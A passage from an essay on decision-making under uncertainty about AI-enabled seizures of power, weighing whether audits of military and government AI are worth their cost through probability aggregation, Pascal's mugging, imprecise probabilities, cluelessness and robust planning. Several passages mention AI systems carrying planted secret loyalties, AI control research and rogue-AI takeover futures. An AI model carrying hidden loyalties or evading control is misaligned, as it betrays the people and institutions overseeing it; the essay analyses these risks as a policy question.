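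The geometric mean has a worse problem as a guide to decisions, because one sufficiently confident sceptic could veto any safeguard. Suppose the lower estimate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion. The arithmetic mean stays at 5%, but the geometric mean drops to about 1 in 95,000. The audits then appear to return a five-hundredth of their cost, even though the higher estimate is still a 10% chance of disaster.

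A single alarmist can distort the arithmetic mean just as badly. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine answer 1 in 100 million and the tenth answers 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100 and a ticket looks like a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case where the numbers are the same but the high estimate is the informed one. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work out how rarely the sequence would occur by chance, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. A formula that uses only the estimates can't distinguish between the two cases.

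The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions and recommends the arithmetic mean for them. A commenter asked about extinction risks for which statistical models fitted to the same data gave estimates many orders of magnitude apart. The author again preferred the mean, arguing that the possibility of a fat tail dominates the uncertainty and that the priority is to rule it out, but the commenter still preferred the median.

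Estimates of AI-enabled seizures look more like competing models than independent forecasts. Most of the thousandfold gap comes from disagreement over whether AI will free plotters from their dependence on soldiers and officials or largely fail to do so. That favours the arithmetic mean, though not equal weights. A person who gave the 1 in 10 model a 5% chance of being right, and the 1 in 10,000 model the rest, would get a mean almost exactly at break-even. Geometric pooling may be a good way to combine forecasts from people who have already weighed both models and each other's arguments. But someone who then has to act on their own spread of beliefs should still take its arithmetic mean.

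### The "Dissolving AI risk" debate

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* puts the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, far below most estimates in the field. The paper is about AI takeover rather than AI-enabled power seizure, but the statistical question is the same. Bates asked 42 people how likely each of six steps was, all of which would have to happen for AI to disempower humanity. A computer then picked one answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

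Low answers count for more than high ones in a chain like this, because the probabilities are multiplied and the result can't exceed the lowest of them. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%. About half of the simulated risks were therefore below 3%, while one in twenty was 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds over all 5,000 results. The arithmetic mean of the same results is about 9.7%, six times as high.

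A funder who has to decide today should use the mean estimate of 9.7% if the benefit of their funding is proportional to the risk. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that people should look at the whole distribution. The distribution does show that most of the expected harm comes from a minority of dangerous worlds, and that finding out whether ours is one of them would be valuable.

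Even that figure may be too low, because the simulation randomly mixes answers from different people and so loses any correlation between one person's answers to different steps. Someone who thinks one step is likely may have a view of AI that makes the next step likely too, but the simulation can pair their answer with a sceptic's. Multiplying Davidson's two 40% estimates may also give too low a result. If the circumstances that let an executive plant a secret loyalty would also help the scheme succeed, the probabilities of the two steps rise and fall together, and the average of their product is higher than the product of their averages.

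### When the safeguard is weakest where the risk is greatest

So far we have assumed that the audits remove 20% of the risk, however large it is. That assumption is doubtful, because the people who might seize power may also be able to abolish the audits. A country with a 10% risk could be one whose president already appoints the auditors and dismisses those who find wrongdoing.

With the even spread, the bottom band contributes 0.03 units of prevented harm, the middle band 0.26 and the top band 2.6. If the audits remove only 5% of the risk in the top band, its contribution falls to 0.65 and the total to 0.94, so the audits no longer cover their cost. Multiplying the averages would hide this. The audits still remove 15% of the risk on average across the three bands, and 15% of 1.4% of 1,000 is 2.2, so they would appear to cover their cost comfortably. The correct method is to multiply probability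 by effectiveness within each band and then average the results. On these figures, the audits have to remove at least 5.5% of the risk in the most dangerous countries to cover their cost.

Effectiveness could also rise with the risk. If the danger is high because nobody checks military AI for secret loyalties, audits have more to find. Doubling their effect in the top band to 40% would raise the total to 5.5 units. Which pattern is more likely depends on the plotter. A company executive who has planted a secret loyalty usually cannot cancel a government audit, but a head of state often can unless the auditors answer to the legislature or the courts. A leader carrying out an executive coup will be filling both of those institutions with loyalists.

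An overall risk of 10% could also mean either that every country faces a 10% risk, or that a seizure is already unavoidable in one country in ten and the others are safe. The expected number of seizures is the same, but in the second case the audits would prevent none of them.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Expected value has a reputation for letting tiny probabilities of enormous harms override common sense. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if he doesn't get it. However small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Holden Karnofsky discussed the problem in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He had met many people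 who thought charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, since any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

A simple check is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold and see whether the recommendation changes. The mugger's argument fails this check. The case for the audits keeps 99% of its strength if one ignores every probability below 1 in 1,000, and 90% if one ignores every probability below 1 in 100. People also routinely insure against risks about as likely as the break-even probability of 1 in 200.

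A donor who pays a thousandth of the cost of the audits lowers the chance of a seizure by about 3 in a million. One taxpayer's share of a flood barrier also has a tiny effect, but few people think this makes the barrier a case of Pascal's mugging. In both cases, the contributions together fund a measure with an appreciable chance of making a difference.

The objection does succeed against an argument that counts every future generation that might live under the resulting dictatorship. If counting them raises the loss from 1,000 to a trillion units, the break-even probability drops to 5 in a trillion. Every estimate in the range is higher than that, and no evidence about coups could change the conclusion. An argument for safeguards is more persuasive if it uses a loss that people can compare with ordinary public spending.

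### Estimates that are too good to be true

Karnofsky's main objection was to taking any rough calculation of expected value at face value, not only the one in the mugging. He did not object to seeking the highest expected value. In his example, a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate also favors well-reviewed items with longer records, by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. The same method would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

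For charities, GiveWell proposed a similar correction. Start with a prior for how much good an action does, here a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If someone estimates the value of an action at X, and the typical error in this estimate is also X, the corrected value is

X / (X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes 0.01, so past a certain point a larger promise from the mugger gives less reason to pay him.

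The formula corrects the audits' estimated return from 2.9 per unit of cost to 0.31, so they fail. But if the price of the audits fell by 90%, their estimated return would rise to 29 and their corrected return would fall to 0.03, so a discount that anybody could verify would make them look worse. The formula assumes that errors grow with the estimate, which is more reasonable for unverified claims than for known prices. The severity of the correction also depends on using a bell curve as the prior, which makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10²² times less likely than the mean. Priors with fatter tails reduce high estimates much less.

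Karnofsky could answer that exceptionally good opportunities are rare because other people usually find them first. That is a good reason for suspicion in general, but it is weaker here if 80,000 Hours is right that only a few dozen people have been looking. He also conceded that the right prior is hard to find. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and nobody has the figures for any of these groups. The right comparison group is at least as unclear for audits against power seizures, so using a prior to correct doubtful estimates runs into the same reference class problem that produced them.

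*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, because they have probably overestimated that option. In the paper's simplest illustration, quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a typical error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chooser expects to gain 0.85 and gets nothing.

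The statistician Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be a good decision, even if the chooser expects too much from it. This is true when all the estimates are equally reliable, but when some are less reliable than others, the choice itself can be wrong. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated 30 charitable projects, half well studied and half speculative. The two kinds were equally good on average, but errors in estimating the speculative ones were four times as large. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

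Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior. If the prior is that a project does nothing, this amounts to multiplying the estimate by

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

In titotal's simulation, the correction factor was 0.8 for well-studied projects and 0.2 for speculative ones. With the mean probability at 1.4%, the audits need to remove only 7% of the risk to pay for themselves. If a planner compared many safeguards and chose the audits because their estimated effect of 20% was the highest, a factor of 0.8 would reduce that estimate to 16%, which is still enough, but a factor of 0.2 would reduce it to 4%, below the 7% needed. No safeguard against AI-enabled seizures has a track record that could be used to work out the right factor, and titotal acknowledges that a badly chosen correction can make matters worse.

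The probability of a seizure needs less correction than the effect of the audits. The curse applies to Davidson's 10% estimate, since people who study a danger tend to be those who already think it large, and a society that considers dozens of possible catastrophes will notice the ones with the highest estimates. However, the even spread already puts two thirds of its weight on probabilities below 1%, and its mean is only a seventh of Davidson's estimate. Cutting the mean again for the same reason would count the doubt twice. A further cut is justified only if the upper limit or the weight on the top band was too high.

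### Losses without a known limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have a limited record for estimating how far the planet might warm, so they are unsure of both the average outcome and how widely the possible outcomes spread. Allowing for uncertainty about the spread produces a fat tail, meaning that as outcomes get worse, their probability falls only slowly. Weitzman combined the fat tail with a common assumption in economics, that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach destitution. The value of the dollar then rises faster than the probability of needing it falls, so the expected benefit of one more dollar guaranteed for the future is infinite.

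The theorem doesn't apply to the example as it stands, though it seems to support almost any spending on safeguards. A probability cannot exceed 1 and the loss is fixed at 1,000, so the expected loss is finite however widely the estimates spread. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem's infinity requires both the fat tail and the unlimited value of the last dollar. Weitzman himself thought that any practical calculation would have to limit how bad things can get, and that the answer would depend on the limit.

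The size of the loss could still have a fat tail. A dictator may be overthrown after a few years, or a regime whose army and police are machines may last for generations and spread to other countries. Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1,000 units, and the chance of losing at least a given amount falls tenfold each time that amount grows tenfold. If losses are capped at a million units, the expected loss is about 7,900 and the break-even probability for the audits falls from 0.5% to 0.06%. If the cap is a billion, it falls to 0.03%. The median estimate of 0.32% would justify the audits under either cap.

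This is a legitimate reason to accept safeguards at lower probabilities, if there is evidence that AI would make a dictatorship harder to end. But the argument then depends on the upper limit on the loss instead of the upper limit on the probability, and there is even less historical evidence about the loss. Weitzman also saw that the same reasoning could apply equally to asteroids, pandemics and other catastrophes with unknown limits, and no government can spend without limit on all of them.

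## What if no single probability can be defended?

So far, the decision has rested on a single probability calculated from the range of estimates. The even spread over orders of magnitude gave 1.4%, above the 0.5% at which the audits break even. Someone who finds every estimate in the range defensible can object that the 1.4% came from the choice of an even spread, not from evidence about seizures of power.

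The mean depends heavily on the choice of spread. Someone who instead gave equal weight to each percentage point would get about 5%. Someone who wrote the risk as "1 in N" and gave equal weight to every N from 10 to 10,000 would get 0.07%. Both were trying to be neutral, but the person who got 0.07% should refuse the audits.

One response is to use *imprecise probability*, which represents a belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single average. Here the set includes everything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, without treating any value as more credible than the rest.

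### Belief as a committee

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The person believes whatever all the members agree on. In the running example, the members agree that the chance of a seizure is below 20%, but disagree about whether the audits are worth paying for.

One argument for using a set of probabilities is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. Asked for a single probability of heads, most people would say 50% for both. With sets, they could say 50% for the tested coin and anything from 0 to 100% for the other. Defenders of single numbers reply that the two beliefs already differ, because one more toss would barely change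 the estimate for the tested coin but would change the other a lot. That is true, but it doesn't explain why somebody would rather bet on the tested coin.

Many people do have such preferences. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Experimental subjects often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single assignment of probabilities fits both. A person who dislikes unknown odds can consistently make both choices. Some economists suggest instead that people choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers a bet knows something they don't.

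Sets of probabilities also suit groups that disagree, such as governments, because averaging the members' probabilities can introduce a dependence between events that no member believes in. Suppose two advisers agree that a plot by a company and a plot by a president would be independent, but one puts the chance of each at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. The average for each plot is 1/2, so if the plots were independent, the chance of both would be 1/4. But the advisers' own figures for both plots are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18.

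Refusing to average makes it harder to learn from evidence. If investigators find a warning sign that is twice as common before a seizure as otherwise, every committee member doubles their odds. The range becomes 0.02% to 18%, but the top is still about 900 times the bottom. A person who started with the whole range from 0 to 100% would still have it after any amount of such evidence, a problem known as belief inertia. Ranges are also hard to score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) cites a proof that any scoring system for them either fails to reward honesty or lets some imprecise forecasts lose to more precise ones.

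### What the decision rules recommend

A person with a set of probabilities, rather than a single one, needs a rule for deciding what to do. If the chance of a seizure is 1 in 10,000, the expected value, counting both the harm and the cost of the audits, is −0.1 without audits and −1.08 with them, so the audits lower it by 0.98 units. If the chance is 1 in 10, the audits raise the expected value by 19 units, from −100 to −81.

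The *Γ-maximin* (gamma-maximin) rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. This favors the audits, because −81 is better than −100.

*Minimax regret* picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, a government with audits would be 0.98 units worse off than one without. At 1 in 10, a government without audits would be 19 units worse off than one with them. The rule therefore again picks audits.

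The *Hurwicz rule* scores each option by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected values, and a more optimistic chooser puts more weight on the highest. The audits score best unless that weight exceeds about 0.95.

*Maximality* forbids an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. *E-admissibility*, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if at least one probability in the set makes it the best available. Both rules permit either doing the audits or going without them.

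| Rule | Figure or test | No audits | Audits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | lowest expected value | −100 | −81 | audits |
| Minimax regret | largest regret | 19 | 0.98 | audits |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | average of highest and lowest expected value | −50.05 | −41.04 | audits |
| Maximality | does an alternative do better at every probability? | no | no | either |
| E-admissibility | is it the best option at some probability? | yes | yes | either |

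The rules that pick the audits avoid relying on a single probability less than they seem to. In this example, Γ-maximin gives the same advice as expected value would if the risk were 10%, because it uses the top of the range. Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule with equal weights give the advice that fits the midpoint, about 5%. A government would pay up to 20 units for the audits under Γ-maximin and up to 10 under minimax regret, but only 2.9 under expected value with the even spread.

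Even the sceptic who capped the risk at 1.2%, and so refused the audits, should accept them under Γ-maximin, since the worst case is −12 without them and −10.6 with them. Minimax regret also favors the audits, since the largest regret is 0.98 with them and 1.4 without them. These cautious rules depend entirely on the ends of the range, which are the least supported estimates. Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who proposed a version of Γ-maximin, therefore first discard probabilities that are not reliable enough. For the audits, the question then becomes whether Davidson's 10% is reliable enough to keep.

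Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this dependence on a chosen number, but they leave many more decisions open. Maximality requires the audits only if they cost less than 0.02 units, and forbids them only if they cost more than 20. Cutting the price by a tenth would change the audits' net value from between −0.98 and +19 to between −0.88 and +19.1, and both rules would still permit either choice. Having no preference therefore differs from thinking the two options equally good, because even a small discount would break a tie.

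The two permissive rules can give different results when there is a third option. Suppose a reduced audit program costs 0.6 units and removes 10% of the risk. It beats the full audits if the chance of a seizure is below 0.4% and beats doing nothing if the chance is above 0.6%, so maximality permits it. But it is never the best of the three, so E-admissibility forbids it. E-admissibility seems right here, because tossing a coin between the full audits and none would remove the same 10% on average for only 0.5 units, whatever the chance of a seizure.

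Cautious rules can also reject a safeguard. Suppose the auditors' access to military AI might help officials who want to seize power, so the audits could remove as much as 20% of the risk or add as much as 5% to it. Their worst case is now −106, and Γ-maximin rejects them. It would support them only if they removed at least 1% of a 1-in-10 risk even in the worst case. The Hurwicz rule also rejects them at any degree of optimism, because the audits are worse than no audits in both the best case and the worst. Minimax regret still favors them, because auditing could turn out at most 6 units worse than not auditing, while not auditing could turn out 19 units worse than auditing. A policymaker who wants to be cautious therefore still has to choose between these rules.

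### Must rational probabilities be sharp?

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would never have an imprecise probability. He admits that imprecision is tempting. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, nobody can say precisely how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest than 54%.

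Elga objects that no good rule connects such ranges to action. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%, and somebody offers you two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know about both in advance and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Your range includes probabilities on both sides of each threshold, so a permissive rule applied to each bet separately allows you to refuse both. But taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both makes no sense.

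Safeguards can have the same structure. Suppose one law restrains AI companies and another restrains officials, and each helps if the plotter is among those it restrains but does harm otherwise. A legislature could treat each law as optional and reject them one after the other, even if passing both was certain to help.

Elga considered several repairs. You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you. It is odd for evidence too vague to support an exact probability to determine an exact price. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, so that you then accept Bet B, but you would be changing your mind about the weather without any new evidence. Elga thinks a rule that you must make plans and stick to them fails too, because a person who cares only about money and is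 deciding on Bet B faces the same possible gains and losses whether or not Bet A came before it.

Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* identifies a mistake in the argument and defends Γ-maximin against it. Someone who follows that rule and thinks ahead will see that if they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B to secure the $5, and that if they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and get nothing. So they accept both. Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but noted that Γ-maximin can require people to pay to avoid information.

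A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how that can happen. Someone paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then takes a yes-or-no question you know nothing about and writes the true answer on the heads side and the false answer on the other. You have a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails, so it is worth 50 cents on average. The coin lands with "yes" facing up. Your probability that it landed heads is now your probability that the answer is yes, which runs from 0 to 100%. The worst case for your bet is now a loss of $2, so under Γ-maximin you should withdraw. Seeing "no" would have had the same effect. If you could withdraw after seeing the coin, you would pay up to 50 cents not to look. This is a serious defect in a rule for governments, which ought to want evidence about their risks.

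*Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also argues that an imprecise rule can forbid refusing both bets. Other critics accept that refusing both is sometimes permissible, and Levi had already embraced this consequence of his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also prove that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong. Perhaps sets of probabilities describe beliefs correctly and nobody has yet found the right rule for acting on them. I would not put much weight on any of the rules in the table until somebody does.

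Even if Elga is right, the dispute over the audits remains. Elga argues that each rational person has a precise probability, but his argument allows different people to have different ones on the same evidence. One official could settle on 1 in 10,000 and another on 1 in 10, and they would still disagree about the audits even though both met Elga's requirement.

### Cluelessness about side effects

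So far the audits have had a known effect on the risk, except in the example where they might backfire. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined a deeper kind of ignorance in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants might become a dictator. Greaves doesn't find this troubling, because *not* helping her is just as likely to produce a dictator. The unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, though almost certainly not in fact.

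Complex cluelessness arises when we have specific reasons to expect an action to have good side effects, different specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments don't mirror each other, so we aren't justified in assuming they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse.

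Trammell (2019) stresses in *Simplifying cluelessness* that being clueless in this sense is more than facing a wide range of possible results. Greaves explores the idea that it means having a set of probabilities that disagree about which act is best. Maximality lets the chooser pick any act that is best under at least one of them. A stricter rule permits an act only if no alternative beats it under *any* probability in the set, so it would forbid both having the audits and not having them. Greaves thinks a third view, that there is no fact about whether either act is permissible, best captures the discomfort people feel.

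Safeguards against power seizure can easily produce complex cluelessness. Audits might expose an AI system's secret loyalty, but they might also reassure the public about systems that remain dangerous, or slow down a democracy that is competing with a dictatorship. A lower price strengthens the case for audits if the only question is whether their benefits are large enough. But if nobody can say whether their effects are good or bad overall, even free audits would be neither better nor worse than none.

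Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) combined the importance of such indirect effects with the maximality rule and concluded that the usual rankings of charitable causes are hard to defend. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, extended the argument to almost everything an altruist might do. His summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), starts from the premise that someone who prefers an action because it is best for everyone, everywhere and at all times must have grounds to expect better total consequences from it than from the alternatives. But DiGiovanni argues that people understand those consequences very coarsely and have never thought of some possibilities. If their understanding is too coarse to tell which action has better consequences, impartial altruism gives them no reason to choose either.

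DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, tested this on AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad aims. The model sorts long-term futures into types, such as one permanently shaped by rogue AI or one shaped by relatively benevolent humans, and gives each a range of values. In one case, the research makes a rogue-AI future 2 percentage points less likely and a benevolent human future 1 point more likely. If the rogue-AI future is worth 0.7 on DiGiovanni's scale, the research has a net value of +0.0058 when the benevolent future is worth 2, but −0.0122 when it is worth only 0.2. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are made up, but argues that nobody can justify narrower ranges.

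The example also shows two separate ways an intervention can fail. Its intended outcome may be no better than the alternative, or it may not achieve that outcome without doing more harm elsewhere.

### Does the argument apply to safeguards?

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to the audits only if we judge them by all their consequences, however distant. Reasonable assumptions about those consequences must also give opposite answers, with no acceptable way to weigh the assumptions against each other. Each of these conditions is open to challenge.

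The best answer is to judge safeguards by something other than their total consequences. DiGiovanni accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people who are clueless about those consequences. A legislature considering audits has duties to its citizens and its constitution, and doesn't first need to work out what is best for the universe. An altruist could likewise set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. This answer works if the case for safeguards rests on protecting a democracy over the next few decades, but not if it rests on the value of the very long-term future.

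Even when judged by effects on the very long-term future, DiGiovanni's ranges support some safeguards more clearly than they support AI control. A future permanently shaped by relatively malevolent humans is worth between −0.5 and 0.1, and one shaped by benevolent humans between 0.2 and 2. A safeguard that moved one percentage point of probability from the malevolent future to the benevolent one would therefore always add value, between 0.001 and 0.025. But if that point went to a rogue-AI future instead, worth between 0 and 1, the result could range from a loss of 0.001 to a gain of 0.015. These invented ranges can't show that safeguards are good, and a seizure of one state need not shape the whole future. They do suggest that it is easier to defend the aim of stopping malevolent rulers than the claim that a particular audit would achieve it without side effects.

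Greaves raises a different doubt, that ordinary decisions have the same structure. Governments deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes also face good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and people who could not decide every time this happened would seem unwell. DiGiovanni replies that everyday choices are different because people understand the mechanisms or have a record of success in similar cases. Audits of AI systems are somewhere in between, because auditing is familiar but has no record of preventing AI-enabled seizures of power.

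Others would still consider long-term effects but reject imprecise probabilities. Grilo (2026), in a post that shares Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects the argument on the ground that probabilities should be precise. In the comments on Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* (2026), which launched an essay competition on DiGiovanni's work, a reader defended treating wholly unknown effects as zero on average and noted that precise estimates have a good record in short-term decisions. DiGiovanni replied that picking one number over many others for no reason is arbitrary, and argues elsewhere that unknown effects need not cancel out, because discovering one should change what people expect of the rest. The record the reader cites supports precise estimates for questions that resolve soon, but it gives less support for a 30-year forecast about AI and hardly any for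 forecasts about the far future.

The remaining objection is to maximality, which lets the most extreme estimate in the set block a recommendation. Suppose the audits cost 0.015 units. They are worth that cost at every probability down to 1 in 10,000, where they save 0.02 units. Adding a single estimate of 1 in 100,000 to the set would make them optional again, however many other estimates favored them. DiGiovanni defends maximality on the grounds that overriding the extreme estimate would require weights that nobody can justify. That position is consistent, but the limits of the set are just as hard to justify, and under maximality they alone can determine whether the audits are recommended.

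A safeguard can satisfy maximality even if these disputes remain unsettled, provided it has enough benefits that don't depend on a seizure. At their original price, the audits would need more than 0.98 units of such benefits to be worth having at every probability in the range. These benefits could come, for example, from finding ordinary faults in military software.

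## Which safeguards are worth having even if the risk is negligible?

If the audits of military and government AI produced more than 1 unit of benefit unrelated to a seizure, they would cover their cost even if the probability of a seizure were zero. Climate planners, who also have to act on uncertain forecasts, call such measures *no-regret*, or "measures worth doing anyway". NAB, Vanuatu's advisory board on climate change, counts a way of cutting emissions as no-regret if its other benefits, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, at least equal its cost to society.

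The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN 2022) quotes a stricter World Bank definition, which requires a measure to be justified in every plausible future, including one without man-made climate change. The difference matters because a safeguard can be worth having when nobody is plotting to seize power and still do harm when somebody is. For example, an office with access to every AI system in the army might find many faults when there is no plot, but its access might also help a plotter who gained control of it.

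*Low-regret* measures may not quite pay for themselves, but they are cheap enough that nobody would much mind having bought them unnecessarily. *Degrees of Change*, a report on what climate warming means for Canada, uses the term in this way. For safeguards, the idea fits into the break-even formula. If B is the value of the benefits that don't depend on a seizure, then

break-even probability = (C − B) / (r × L).

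Audits that cost 1 unit and found 0.9 units' worth of ordinary software faults would break even at a seizure probability of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 200. If nobody ever attempted a seizure, the audits would waste only 0.1 units.

A *robust* measure does acceptably well across the whole range of plausible assumptions, though it may not be the best choice under any of them. Hallegatte (2010) used architecture to show why this is difficult. Designing a building for the climate of Cordoba is no harder or more expensive than designing one for Paris, but an architect who doesn't know which climate to expect needs a building that can cope with both. If the audits had no ordinary benefits and the risk were at the low end of the plausible range, almost all the money spent on them would be wasted, but their cost is small compared with what a government could lose by not having them.

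### How robust decision making works

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a method developed at the research organization RAND for finding robust policies under "deep uncertainty". This is when people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

The planner proposes a policy, and a computer tests it in hundreds or even millions of possible futures, each combining one guess about every uncertain factor. For each future, the computer calculates the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best alternative. The planner then identifies what the futures with the largest regret have in common, changes the policy to cope with them, and repeats the process until willing to accept the failures that remain.

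Minimax regret judges a policy by the future in which its regret is largest. Lempert and colleagues instead look for a policy with small regret in most futures, under several ideas of what counts as a good result, and then describe the futures where its regret is large. Planners don't have to agree on probabilities at the start. Once only a few kinds of failure remain, they can ask how likely those failures would have to be for another policy to be a better choice.

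In their test case, economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, every fixed policy failed in some plausible future. The most promising policy set environmental milestones for the next ten years and adjusted its measures each year to meet them, as long as costs stayed within a limit.

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes a more practical use. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California planned to use 75% more groundwater by 2025 and to recycle over six times as much wastewater. The plan would work well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter. The researchers ran it through 200 scenarios with less rain and counted it as a failure if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years. It failed in nearly 120 of them. High costs were likely only if three things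 happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change had a large effect on imported water, and less water seeped into the ground.

When the researchers changed the plan so that the agency added new measures whenever its reserves ran low, failures fell to about 30. Adopting every improvement immediately removed almost all the failures. *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities* (Miro, 2022) reports a larger exercise for another Californian district, with 1,872 futures.

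Nobody has a model of power seizures as good as these models of water supply, but planners can follow the same steps by hand. Suppose a future has a 10% risk and the president can dismiss the auditors. The audits then prevent nothing and waste 1 unit. Suppose also that auditors who answer to the legislature would cost 1.5 units and still remove 15% of the risk, for a net gain of 13.5 units. The original audits then have a regret of 14.5 units. Changing who appoints the auditors fixes this failure but costs an extra 0.5 units in every future, including the safe ones. Planners would next test the new design against a president who has filled the legislature with loyalists.

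The method doesn't remove the dispute about probabilities. The plan failed in 120 of 200 scenarios, but that doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because the researchers deliberately chose drier futures. Someone also has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and a sceptic could object to including any future with a 10% risk of seizure. Still, people can agree more easily that a future is worth testing than on how probable it is.

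### Support from people who doubt the danger

Some safeguards also appeal to people who don't expect superintelligent AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. On this view, concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding matter far more than a machine that escapes control. They reject cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe because no useful reference class or precise model exists for estimating it.

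Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage from shocks and recover from them. They divide the measures into four groups and call three of them no-regret, meaning worth having however large the risk turns out to be. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and skills through research funding, transparency requirements and technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harmful incidents. The fourth group promotes competition and open models, whose inner workings anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor favor this group cautiously, because its measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience also matters for diffuse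 risks, not only for possible catastrophes.

Several of these measures also appear in *AI-Enabled Coups*, even though Davidson and colleagues start from the opposite assumption about how powerful AI will become. This is good evidence that the measures don't depend on one view of AI, but weaker evidence that they are no-regret in the economic sense, meaning worth their cost in any future. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the measures would help in any future, but give no estimates of cost.

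### Sorting the proposed safeguards

The table classifies nine safeguards by how worthwhile they would be if nobody ever tried to seize power. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured most of these costs and benefits.

| Safeguard | Benefit without any seizure risk | Main cost | Possible backfire | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | exposes fraud and unsafe products | leaks, groundless complaints | little | no-regret |
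| Transparency about capabilities and internal use | helps governments prepare for other AI risks | loss of trade secrets | alarms rivals who learn they are behind | no-regret for basic facts, low-regret for detailed records |
| Security against insiders | stops spies, thieves and careless staff | slower research, legal exposure | gives executives an excuse to restrict access | no-regret for basic controls, low-regret for controls on executives |
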